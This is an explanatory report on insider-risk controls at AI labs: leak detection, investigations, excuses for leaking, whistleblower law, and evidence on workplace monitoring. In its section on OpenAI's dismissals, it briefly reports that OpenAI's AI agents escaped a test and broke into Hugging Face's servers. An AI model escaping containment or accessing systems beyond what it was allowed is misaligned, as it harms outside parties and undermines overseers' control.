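If a person who understands the work sees an action, software doesn't have to judge it. Two-party authorisation provides this human review for the most sensitive actions. For less sensitive ones, a system can notify a document's owner whenever someone outside the team downloads it. The owner may see at once that the download makes no sense, and the person downloading knows the owner will be notified. Owners will stop reading the notices if they get fifty a day.

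A lab can also plant decoys, such as a false password or a folder that appears to contain an unreleased model. Because nobody needs them for work, an attempt to use one is much stronger evidence of theft than an unusually large download. Curious employees will still open some, and so will AI agents searching a code repository for an employee. Decoys work best against someone who is exploring, and would not catch an engineer who takes only familiar files.

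Marking each employee's copy of a document helps a lab trace a leak. Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that Tesla had once found a leaker by sending everyone what looked like the same email, with a different pattern of single and double spaces between sentences in each copy. Thirteen such gaps allow 8,192 patterns, enough to give each of 5,000 employees their own. A leaker can defeat this by retyping or summarising the text. The mark also only shows whose copy leaked, so it points to the wrong employee if someone photographs a colleague's screen.

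None of these measures would find a hidden microphone. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's technical surveillance countermeasures team, which looks for bugs, found the recorder during a sweep of the conference room. The device was in a USB port on the back of the television, behind a small piece of toilet paper.

A sweep team can use a receiver to detect the radio signal from a bug that transmits, but may have to search by hand for one that only records to a memory card. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan researched both "live listening" and recording to a card, according to The Jerusalem Post. The longer the interval between sweeps, the more a bug can collect. If a team sweeps a room every 30 days, a bug planted at a random time will record for 15 days on average before the next sweep. A thief who knows the schedule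 can plant one the day after a sweep and record for almost the full month.

### From an alert to a name

After a leak, investigators usually start with everyone who had access and try to narrow the list. Suppose reporters obtain three documents, each opened by 500 of the lab's 5,000 employees. Because members of a team read the same documents, dozens of people could have opened all three, nearly all of them innocent. If people opened documents at random, the number would be about five.

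Logs identify accounts and badges, which somebody else may have used, as happened in the British council fraud and with Ding's badge at Google. More records from the same source may repeat the same mistake, so investigators need a different kind of evidence, such as a mark in the leaked text, a camera recording or a transfer to a personal account.

Errors at this stage can harm innocent employees. An engineer may lose access to a project, or spend weeks on leave while colleagues guess at the reason. Dismissal is worse, particularly for someone whose right to stay in the country depends on the job. Moore and colleagues name false accusations as one difficulty in testing their method in real organisations, and they insist that employers treat departing employees consistently.

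A lab can reduce the harm from false alarms by checking harmless explanations first. Before naming anyone, investigators can ask a document's owner whether a certain team needed it. They can also keep the list of suspects from managers who decide on pay and promotion, and record why they cleared someone so the next false alarm doesn't restart the inquiry.

Public suspicion can also go beyond the evidence. The complaint in the OpenAI case does not allege spying. But when the case became known, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, presented it as a reason to win the "global super intelligence race", The Jerusalem Post reports.

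### What the labs do

The largest labs now employ people for this work. Anthropic has recruited "internal risk" staff from American intelligence agencies. Its job advertisement *Insider Risk Investigator* describes a team that works to "deter, identify, investigate and mitigate" risks to the company's people and data. The company seeks experience in both human and technical investigations, and in a September 2025 advertisement it also sought knowledge of hardware forensics, the examination of devices for evidence.

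OpenAI's *Insider Risk Detection Engineer* (2025) is a job building and tuning the systems that flag unusual behaviour. A related job at OpenAI involves investigating what those systems find and developing indicators of insider threats. OpenAI has also sought an investigator for its unreleased products and confidential hardware, who would cover suppliers and shipping companies as well as employees. Looking beyond employees is sensible, given that Mistral's model leaked from a customer.

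Advertisements show what a company wants to do, but not how many alerts its staff check or how many prove false. The known investigations give a little more evidence. In February 2025 Meta said it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company. OpenAI's disputed claim about the employee who returned to Apple suggests that OpenAI can at least reconstruct transfers to personal accounts. In both cases the company believed the information had already left.

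### Before the loss or after it

A method that reveals every theft a week after it happens would protect model weights poorly, because nobody can recover a copied model. The same delay might be tolerable for a product plan, which the lab can change.

| Means | When the lab finds out | What it may still save |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's approval | Before the copy leaves | Everything |
| An alert on a slow transfer | While the copy is leaving | The rest of the file |
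| A decoy | While the thief is searching | Whatever the thief has not reached |
| A departure review | After the copying, perhaps before the thief goes | The files, if the thief has not passed them on |
| A sweep | After some of the recording | Later conversations, and any recording still on the device |
| A marked document | After the leak | Later documents |

Discovering a theft late can still stop the same person from stealing again, show the lab which control failed, and support a lawsuit against a rival that uses the material. It may also deter others if staff hear about it, though deterrence does nothing about the copy already taken.

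A lab that acts earlier has to act on weaker evidence. It could hold every suspicious transfer until someone has checked it, but at the error rates above, this would interrupt about 50 innocent people a week. It makes more sense to automatically hold only the few kinds of transfer that could contain weights, and to let most documents through and review them afterwards. This leaves algorithmic secrets exposed, because a single document can leave in seconds, before anyone reviews it.

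Waiting to dismiss a suspect can also produce better evidence. Forlini reports that OpenAI worked with the FBI on when to dismiss Alfozan, to avoid disrupting the investigation, and dismissed him on 9 October, nine days after the sweep. During that time the company restricted his access to its systems and parts of the office, put him on leave and took back his equipment. He allegedly still got into the conference room on 5 October. Forlini calls this a continued breakdown in security, but the FBI also got its footage from that visit.

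OpenAI could wait because it had already removed the recorder. A lab that noticed weights leaving through a slow connection would have to stop the transfer at once, even if that warned the thief and left prosecutors with a weaker case.

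## Can clear rules and fair treatment remove the excuses for leaking?

Someone who sells model weights to a foreign state knows it is theft. An engineer who keeps a folder of old code may think of it as a souvenir, and a researcher who sends a document to a reporter may think of it as a duty. Locks and alerts can stop these people without changing how they see their actions. Two of the five aims of situational prevention, removing excuses and reducing provocations, address those views.

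### The excuses people give themselves

In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that most young delinquents accept the same rules as everyone else, but break a rule after finding a reason it doesn't apply this time. They called this neutralisation, because the excuse neutralises the guilt that would otherwise stop them. The excuse comes before the offence, so an employer might be able to remove it in time to prevent a leak.

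They described five kinds of excuse, and each is easy to imagine at an AI lab. A departing employee can deny responsibility ("they gave me no time to sort my files"), deny that anyone is harmed ("they still have the original"), or deny that there is a real victim ("they had it coming"). An employee can also condemn the accusers ("this company trained its models on other people's books") or appeal to a higher loyalty ("the public should know"). Later researchers added more, including "everybody does it".

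Mikko Siponen and Anthony Vance applied the idea to computer security at work in *Neutralization* (2010). They gave employees short stories about somebody breaking a security rule and asked how likely they would be to do the same. Those who accepted the excuses were much more likely to say they would. The threat of punishment added little to the prediction once the analysis included the excuses.

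That result reflects what people say they would do, and the rules were everyday ones. It also can't establish whether the excuse or the rule-breaking came first, since someone who already shares passwords has a motive to agree that sharing them is harmless. Jordan Barlow and colleagues came closer to a causal test in *Don't Make Excuses!* (2013) by varying the security messages that accompanied stories about passwords. Messages that rebutted the excuses worked about as well as messages about punishment. But this study also measured intentions, and a lab would need a much stronger effect to rely on such messages to protect its weights.

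### Matching the excuse to the measure

| Excuse | Measure that weakens it |
|---|---|
| "I wrote it" | A plain rule on who owns work code, with a list of what leavers may keep |
| "Everyone keeps files" | The same rule for everyone, including managers and star researchers |
| "It was already in my account" | Company devices and accounts for all work |
| "I didn't know it was confidential" | A prompt at the moment of copying |
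| "They gave me no time" | A supervised handover before the last day |
| "The public should know" | A protected way to report a danger |

The first excuse is common. In a 2013 survey for Symantec, which sold data-protection software, 44% of employees thought that a developer who writes code for a company has some ownership of it. Linwei Ding used a version of this excuse at Google despite the agreements he had signed, so a rule in a contract is evidently not enough to stop someone who is trying to build a company.

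A rule on ownership works better if it lets engineers keep some things when they leave. They are entitled to take their general skills to the next job, and if a lab claims everything in their heads, they are likely to ignore the whole rule. The lab could let them keep their published papers, performance reviews and personal notes, but not code, experimental results or unpublished methods. Some cases will be harder to decide, such as a half-finished idea that an engineer had before joining, so somebody has to be available to answer questions about them.

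Companies usually explain such rules in training. Padayachee (2015), in *An Insider Threat Neutralisation Mitigation model predicated on Cognitive Dissonance (ITNMCD)*, collects reasons to expect little from that training. Giving everyone the same course bores many people and makes some hostile, and moral messages have little influence on people with a strong desire for approval. Training also happens months before the temptation to leak arises.

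When an employee starts to drag a file to a personal account, a prompt can name the file's owner, warn that the account is outside the company, and ask the employee to cancel or give a reason. An honest employee learns something from this and usually cancels, while a dishonest one can type a false reason but can no longer plead ignorance. This helps investigators because, as Padayachee points out, someone who took data on purpose may claim it was a mistake, and deliberate and accidental cases are hard to tell apart. Like notices to a document's owner, prompts have to be rare to work.

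Padayachee goes further and proposes a system that would tempt employees with a decoy and challenge their excuses as they tried to take it, in the hope that they could no longer use those excuses when a real opportunity came. Participants in the evaluation only reasoned about the design and its possible deficiencies, so it cannot show whether the system prevents theft. Tempting staff with decoys would also give them a new grievance against the lab.

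### Apple, OpenAI and the personal cloud account

Apple and OpenAI are arguing in court about several of these excuses. Apple sued on 10 July 2026, accusing OpenAI, its hardware chief Tang Tan and a former iPhone engineer, Chang Liu, of taking trade secrets to help OpenAI build consumer devices. Apple alleges the two men told new recruits how to avoid scrutiny when leaving Apple, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). Apple also says both men opened internal Apple files after leaving the company.

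Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself to Blame in Trade-Secret Fight* describes a filing from the end of August in which OpenAI denies that anyone stole anything and blames Apple's procedures. OpenAI claims that Apple encourages staff to use personal iCloud accounts for work, so departing employees struggle to separate their own files from the company's. It also claims that Apple escorts them out at once, without time to return devices or transfer files. Liu said he opened documents only to help former colleagues who kept contacting him. Tan, who spent 24 years at Apple, said he had returned his prototypes and kept only non-confidential material, including a checklist for departing employees.

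These claims would all count as neutralisations if they were untrue, but they may be true. If Apple did let people mix work and personal files, finding an Apple document in a former employee's iCloud account proves very little. But that mixing does not explain why anyone could still open internal files after leaving. Apple could have prevented that by closing the accounts and giving Liu's colleagues someone else to ask.

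Apple argues that there is strong evidence that its information was taken and that the problem is widespread. In August it said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, which it called "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI has hired roughly 400 people from Apple. In October, when the judge called Apple's request to inspect devices a "huge ask", Apple's lawyer offered to limit it, saying that OpenAI had "a few bad apples", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). That phrase is close to the dispositional view of crime and OpenAI's defence to the situational one, although each company had obvious reasons for its choice.

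Poor procedures can also weaken a company's case, because American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. In *It's not our fault if you can't keep trade secrets* (2026), AppleInsider, which consulted an attorney, doubts that a defense based on this requirement will work for OpenAI.

So far the judge, Edward Davila, has leaned towards Apple. On 14 October he said he was "highly likely" to forbid former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information. OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed material and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. Later that month Davila ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about its employees' devices and its recruitment (AppleInsider, *Judge grants yet more of Apple's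 requests for OpenAI information*, 2026). In November OpenAI countersued, accusing Apple of taking its secrets and targeting suppliers who work with both companies (AppleInsider, *OpenAI counter-sues Apple over trade secret theft*, 2026). The trial will not start before July 2027.

The countersuit follows OpenAI's disputed claim about the employee who sent files to personal accounts before returning to Apple. OpenAI says the files included images of unreleased hardware and information about suppliers, and that the employee presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple replies that its policies forbid using a former employer's secrets. If OpenAI is right, its own staff could also move confidential files to personal accounts, the weakness it criticises at Apple.

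When an employee resigns, a lab can cut off their access to weights and code immediately without escorting them straight out. It can then set aside a few supervised hours for them to hand back devices, check personal accounts for work files, and sign a list of what they are keeping. The lab can combine this with a review of what they recently copied. The process makes it much harder for them to explain away a work file that turns up later.

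### Do moral reminders work?

The idea of reminding people to be honest just before they might cheat became popular largely because of two studies that have not held up.

*The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008), by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely, tested whether a moral reminder reduces cheating. Students solved number puzzles for money and, in some groups, reported their own scores without anyone checking. Beforehand, some tried to recall the Ten Commandments and others recalled ten books from school. Among those who could cheat, the Commandments group reported 1.45 fewer solved puzzles, which suggested that the reminder had made them more honest.

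In 2018 Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published a repeat of the experiment in which 25 laboratories followed one agreed plan. The main analysis covered 4,674 people. Those who recalled the Commandments reported solving an average of 0.11 *more* puzzles than those who recalled books, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The other study, published by Lisa Shu and colleagues in 2012, reported that people who sign a form at the top, before filling it in, are more honest than people who sign at the bottom. Their most impressive evidence came from a car insurer, whose customers seemed to report about 10% more driving if they signed first. In 2020 the same researchers and two others reported that they could not replicate the effect in new experiments. A year later the researchers behind the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurer's data. About as many cars had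 supposedly covered 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had covered more than 50,000, which is nothing like how people drive. The journal retracted the paper.

*Honesty on the Streets* (2013), by Gerald Pruckner and Rupert Sausgruber, studied newspapers sold on trust in the streets of Austria. A notice appealing to honesty raised payments, though it didn't change the behaviour of dishonest customers, and a notice about the law had no effect. If employees are similar, a moral message may improve the conduct of people who already have some scruples about taking files, but it will not deter a spy.

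So a lab should not expect much from an oath, a poster about integrity, or moving the signature on its code of conduct. The failed experiments are weaker evidence about ownership rules and prompts shown when someone copies files, because these do more than remind people of morality. Everyone in the puzzle experiment knew that inflating a score was cheating, but a departing employee may not know whether a notebook of experimental results belongs to the company. A prompt settles that question and creates a record, which raises the risk for anyone who carries on. Any benefit may come from the information and the added risk, and have little to do with conscience.

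### Grievances

An employee who feels cheated has a ready excuse for leaking. In *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990), Jerald Greenberg studied factories whose owner temporarily cut pay by 15%. Theft was higher during the cut than before or after it, and higher than at a factory where pay did not change. It rose less where managers explained the cut thoroughly and with some sympathy than where they barely explained it.

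Greenberg's study is better evidence than most on the subject because he measured theft rather than intentions. But it compares only a few factories, which may have differed in other ways, and it covers only ordinary factory theft. A well-paid researcher who loses a dispute over credit may react differently. Still, the finding suggests that a lab can reduce the harm from an unwelcome decision by explaining it, which takes little effort and doesn't require reversing the decision.

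OpenAI's exit terms are an example of how a lab can give its staff a grievance. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign a lasting promise not to criticise it, and its documents allowed it to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. After reporters published the terms, chief executive Sam Altman apologised, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and dropped the condition. Leaked documents helped expose the policy, so at least one leak from an AI lab helped correct something the lab itself came to regard as wrong.

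### Selling, leaking and reporting

The word "leak" covers acts with different motives, and a measure that suits one can be useless or harmful against another.

Someone who leaks for gain wants a job, money or a head start for a new company, and usually wants nobody else to have the material. Ownership rules and an orderly process for leaving may dissuade people who are only half committed, but stopping the others depends on access limits and detection.

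People leak to the press for many reasons, including anger, vanity, a wish to influence an internal argument, and a sincere belief that the public is being misled. Some leaks are gossip about a product launch. A lab may reasonably forbid these, but if it pursues the source of every embarrassing story as hard as it would pursue someone who stole model weights, its staff may conclude that it is hiding something.

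A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, such as a director, a regulator or, if those fail, the public. The report may contain confidential information, and the whistleblower may also be angry or ambitious, but its content and recipient distinguish it from a leak. To show that a company ignored a failed safety test, an employee needs the test result and the emails about it. Neither the employee nor the regulator needs the model weights.

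A protected channel for raising concerns lets the lab distinguish employees who are worried about a danger from those who use such worries as an excuse. A worried employee can report the danger there, which does less damage than going to a newspaper. Someone who ignores a working channel and sends a training recipe to a competitor will find it harder to claim, even privately, that the public needed to know. But if managers receive a complaint and do nothing, they give the employee both a reason to be angry and an excuse to leak.

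Reports can also help the company. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* that American firms whose staff used internal hotlines more went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. The hotlines may not be the cause, since well-run firms may inspire more reports. Still, the result is evidence against treating a large number of complaints as a sign of disloyalty.

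### The three dismissals at OpenAI

The boundary between these acts is in dispute at OpenAI. On 1 October 2026 the company confirmed that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*, they had allegedly given company details to an outside group that tests AI models, and a person familiar with the matter said that some of the details concerned how OpenAI's systems are built.

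The three were Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, both safety researchers, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was its technical contact.

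Each of the three gives a different account of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was because of the way he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies ever sharing its intellectual property. He was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that Balesni consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

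Wang says OpenAI fired her for reading an executive's email. The case did not involve sharing anything outside the company. By her account, she was given access to the inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared among her own, and she says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. Access that expired automatically would have prevented the incident and the argument about it.

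OpenAI denies that it was punishing dissent. It says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", each more than once, and that the violations went beyond the work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also told reporters that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

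OpenAI has not published the rules it says the three broke or described the violations, perhaps because doing so would reveal more confidential information or expose it to a lawsuit. The three have not published the messages they sent. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who is right, and the answer may differ for each of the three.

The disagreement about whether the rules were clear is easier to assess. Korbak and colleagues say the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along. If so, employees had to guess what they could send to METR. OpenAI had some warning that limits on sharing material with outside researchers could cause trouble. In April 2024 it fired two researchers over alleged leaks, and one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said the reason was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses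 three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*).

A lab that brings in outside evaluators can avoid much of the guesswork about what staff may share by listing the kinds of material evaluators may see, naming someone to decide doubtful cases within a day, and sending documents through a shared workspace that records them. The workspace then protects employees who use it from later accusations and leaves no innocent reason to send a file by private message. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations.

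The three also warn that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They have an interest in making this claim, but even a justified dismissal could plausibly frighten colleagues if it is unexplained, because they can't tell which conduct to avoid. On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers.

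### What the law protects

| Law | Whom it protects | Whom they may tell | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can investigate | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or the employer | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |
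| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | People who learn of a breach through their work | The employer, national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public | Reporting tool open since November 2025; the directive has covered the AI Act since August 2026 |

SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models. It protects employees who report concerns if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors quarterly.

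These protections are narrow. SB 53 may not cover an engineer who discovers a danger but whose job doesn't involve managing such risks. METR, a private organisation, is not a permitted recipient, so the act would probably not have protected the sharing that OpenAI complains of, even if it revealed a serious danger. Newspapers are not permitted recipients either. Another California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking in general, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

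Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill would close part of this gap by covering failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect people who report a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. An employee who found that any engineer could copy the weights could tell the government with legal protection against dismissal, so the bill would help against insider theft as well as concealment. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

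The EU's channel is the most open of the three. Anyone with a professional connection to a model provider can report a suspected breach to the AI Office through an encrypted online tool, anonymously if they wish. The directive also protects some people who go public, for example if the authorities have failed to act on a report in time or the danger is imminent. Employees therefore have a reason to wait for the authorities' deadline before going public. A researcher in San Francisco can use the tool, but would find it much harder to enforce European protection against an American employer.

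Secrecy agreements do not prohibit every disclosure. Since 2016, a federal law has given people immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A lab can reduce confusion by putting this exception next to its rule against leaking.

The lab's own security measures can undermine these channels. Software that flags unusual downloads will also flag an employee who collects evidence for a regulator, and if the alert goes to the manager whom the report is about, the channel is no longer safe to use. Compartmentation also makes anonymity harder. If only twenty people know about a failed test, an anonymous report about it has at most twenty possible authors, and the access logs may narrow that to three. A lab can separate the people who receive reports from the insider-risk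 team and forbid that team to search for the source of a protected report, but employees still have to believe that the lab will follow both rules.

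## Does reducing opportunity work on employees?

Most evaluations of situational prevention concern strangers such as burglars, car thieves and shoplifters. An AI lab needs to know whether the same measures work on people who already have a pass and a password. Research on employees and computer security comes closest, but it relies mostly on self-reports. The studies that measured actual theft and fraud by insiders took place in workplaces such as restaurants and call centres.

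### Cameras, street lights and shop tags

In 2019 Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and colleagues pooled 40 years of research on security cameras. Crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras relative to places without them, and by 37% in car parks, but cameras had no clear effect on violence. A 2022 review by Welsh and colleagues linked better street lighting to a fall in crime of about 14%. In shops, Aiden Sidebottom and colleagues found that visible security tags tended to reduce theft more than discreet ones, which fits the idea that thieves respond to the risk they can see.

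Few of the underlying studies assigned the measures at random. Councils often install cameras after a bad year, when crime might have fallen anyway, and they may add guards or lighting at the same time. The averages also mean less to a lab than to a car park, where losing a third fewer cars is a good result, because a lab cannot get its weights back after a single theft.

Randomised experiments on computer crime are rarer. David Maimon and colleagues (2014) set up computers on an American university's network for hackers to break into, and showed some of the intruders a warning. The warning shortened their visits but did not make them leave immediately. The intruders were outsiders, so they did not risk losing a job as employees would.

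### Auditing people who handle money

Officials who spend public money are closer to a lab's staff, because their work gives them the opportunity to steal. Benjamin Olken tested audits in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with government funds. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of an audit, but Olken had some told in advance that an audit was certain. Engineers then estimated what each road had actually cost. The share of spending that was unaccounted for was eight percentage points lower in the villages told to expect an audit, but a good deal of money still went missing, perhaps because officials expected to explain the figures away.

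Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky studied a crackdown on corruption in the public hospitals of Buenos Aires. The city began comparing the prices that hospitals paid for basic supplies, and those prices fell by 15% in the first nine months. They later rose but stayed 10% below the old level. While checking was most intense, officials' pay made no difference to the prices. Once checking had eased to a moderate level, hospitals with better-paid officials paid less for supplies. A good salary discourages corruption only when corrupt officials risk losing it.

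### Theft in 392 restaurants

The most detailed study of employee theft, *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), examined what happened when five American restaurant chains installed software that looks for theft by waiters and bartenders. Its data covered 392 restaurants in 38 states over about two years.

In the most common trick, a customer pays for a drink and the server moves that drink, in the till system, to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same thing. The server then reprints the first bill without the drink and pockets the difference. In other tricks, the server cancels or refunds an item after the customer has paid in cash. The software sent managers a weekly report of suspected cases. Its makers designed it to miss a lot of theft so that it would rarely accuse anyone wrongly, and the suspected theft it reported averaged only $108 per restaurant per week.

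The supplier's team installed the software on its own schedule, which had little to do with how much theft each restaurant had. Pierce and colleagues could therefore compare restaurants that had the software with others still waiting for it. The supplier also ran its detection program on records from before the installation, so the researchers could see thefts that managers never saw.

After restaurants installed the software, detected theft fell by about $24 a week, or 22%. The drop grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, although not all the same restaurants were observed in both months. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7%, and tips rose slightly. The revenue gain was more than 100 times the drop in detected theft. Servers may have worked harder for tips once stealing became riskier, or the software may have stopped a great deal of theft it could not detect.

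Pierce and colleagues then asked whether the same people had changed their behavior or managers had replaced the thieves. They compared each restaurant with itself over time, which would pick up any change in who worked there, and each server with their own earlier conduct. Detected theft fell by five to six cents per hour worked in both comparisons, so nearly all of the improvement came from existing staff. Most managers did not fire the people the software identified, because training new servers was expensive and they would have had to replace so many. They tended to tell staff about the software instead.

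Disposition mattered too. The software's retrospective check flagged 4,034 servers, roughly 18% of the total, for at least one theft before installation. After installation, these people became more likely to leave. Their departures did not cluster in the two weeks after an alert, as they would have if managers had been firing them. Pierce and colleagues think many left for restaurants where stealing was easier. In the 2013 draft, they concluded that employee misconduct was "primarily a result of managerial policies". The results support only the weaker claim in the published version (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015), that misconduct was "not solely a function of individual differences in ethics or morality".

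The study has some weaknesses. A server who learned to hide theft better would disappear from the alerts without stealing less, though the rise in revenue counts against this as the main explanation. The researchers could not see whether people took more food from the kitchen. The supplier began sending managers rankings of servers' productivity at the same time. Bartenders, whom it did not rank, showed similar gains in sales, but the evidence that they stole less was weaker.

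Restaurant servers who steal take a few dollars at a time and have to keep doing it, so a small increase in the risk of being caught each time adds up, but someone who copies a training recipe may need to take that risk only once.

### Who cheats when nobody is checking?

When checking slackens, most employees should take advantage if opportunity is all that matters, but few should if loyalty is reliable. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues tested this in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002) by varying how closely a company checked on its telephone fundraisers.

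The fundraisers could earn more by reporting pledges that nobody had made. The company checked for this by calling back some of the supposed donors. In the experiment, it reduced the checking that employees could notice but still collected enough information for the researchers to see who was inventing pledges.

A significant fraction of employees were what Nagin and colleagues call "rational cheaters", who invented more pledges when the risk of being caught fell. A substantial proportion did not change their behavior. How employees responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them. This could mean that fair treatment makes people honest when they are unobserved, or that people who cheat justify it by thinking badly of their employer.

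The call centre results do not fully support either approach to insider risk. Many employees did not need watching, so a lab that treats all its staff as potential thieves is wrong about many of them. But a lab has to worry about its least trustworthy employee, and it does not help much that the average employee is trustworthy. If only one person in ten would exploit an unguarded chance to take something valuable, a group of 20 people with access to the weights would have an 88% chance of including at least one such person. The real proportion is presumably far lower, because inventing a pledge is a much smaller step than selling weights to a foreign state, but the call centre still shows why it is not enough for most employees to be loyal.

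### What employees say about computer security

*Motivation and opportunity based model to reduce information security insider threats* (Safa, Maple and colleagues, 2018) applied all five aims of situational prevention to office workers with access to company data. The researchers collected 518 usable questionnaires from staff at South African e-commerce, banking and insurance companies, who marked how far they agreed with 51 statements. From the answers, the researchers estimated how strongly a negative attitude to misconduct was linked to each aim and to each of four kinds of social bond, such as commitment to the company's policies.

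| Factor | Estimated link with attitude | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the company's policies | 0.74 | Yes |
| Increasing the effort | 0.71 | Yes |
| Increasing the risks | 0.69 | Yes |
| Involvement in security work | 0.69 | Yes |
| Reducing the rewards | 0.62 | Yes |
| Personal norms | 0.52 | Yes |
| Removing excuses | 0.50 | Yes |
| Reducing provocations | 0.40 | No |
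| Attachment to the company | 0.40 | No |

Taken at face value, the results support relying on loyalty about as well as reducing opportunity, since commitment has the highest estimate. They are also a poor reason to ignore provocations, whose link narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.061, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). In the simple correlations that Safa and colleagues report, provocations are as closely related to attitude as effort is (0.64), and excuses are much less so (0.26). The order of importance therefore depends heavily on how the statistical model divides up overlapping factors.

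A more basic problem is the questionnaire's wording. To measure the effect of risk, it asked people whether they agreed that "Probability of identification affects my attitude to be careful about my behaviour". Agreeing with this endorses the hypothesis but does not establish that the person would behave differently if identification became less likely. Conduct was also self-reported, through statements such as "I never jeopardize information security with my behaviour", which a thief has good reason to agree with. One statement, that misconduct is unacceptable "for me", appears in the published list under both personal norms and attitude, with average scores of 3.84 and 4.22. The researchers dropped the personal norms version before their main analysis, but the gap suggests either an error in the list or inconsistent answers to the same statement.

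The respondents may also have included no serious thief. If one employee in a thousand would steal something important, a sample of 518 has about a 60% chance of containing none. Surveys like this are more useful for studying everyday carelessness, which most people are guilty of and will sometimes admit. The studies of excuses and password-sharing have the same limitation.

Padayachee checked how well existing security advice matches the situational techniques. All 19 items on a standard list of good practice matched at least one technique. By her count, 32% of them increase the effort and 26% increase the risks, while only 11% reduce the rewards. The list had no item on two-person approval, which RAND's plan for protecting weights relies on, and Padayachee proposed adding it.

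Comparing the two lists is useful for finding gaps, but it doesn't test effectiveness. Padayachee treats the match as a point in favour of the situational approach, but the lists could agree and both be wrong. The good-practice list came from cases in which an insider had already done harm, and nobody compared those employers with similar ones that had avoided it.

### How far the evidence reaches

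The table puts the work most like a lab's situation first.

| Evidence | People | Outcome | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safa and colleagues | Office staff with access to company data | Their own answers | One questionnaire, with no change in controls |
| Nagin and colleagues | Telephone fundraisers | Invented pledges | Experimental changes in checking |
| Pierce and colleagues | Restaurant servers | Theft that software could detect | Restaurants that received the software at different times |
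| Olken | Village officials | Missing road money | Random assignment of audits |
| Piza, Welsh and colleagues | Mostly strangers | Recorded crime | Areas with and without cameras |

The call-centre and restaurant studies deserve the most weight because they measured the actual behaviour of employees who had legitimate access and understood the systems they were abusing. None of the research in the table took place at an AI lab or involved anyone a foreign state was paying.

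It also tests some measures much better than others. Audits, callbacks and theft-detection software all raise the risk of being caught, so they work only if the person notices the risk and cares about it. Limits on access or outgoing data depend much less on psychology, and outside testers can look for gaps in them. With monitoring, a lab has to predict how people will react, and some of the research suggests they may react badly.

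### When control backfires

The best-known experiment on this is a two-player game. The agent starts with 120 points and can give some to the principal, who receives two points for each one given. Before the agent decides, the principal may set a minimum. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, found that most agents gave less when the principal set one, and many of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust.

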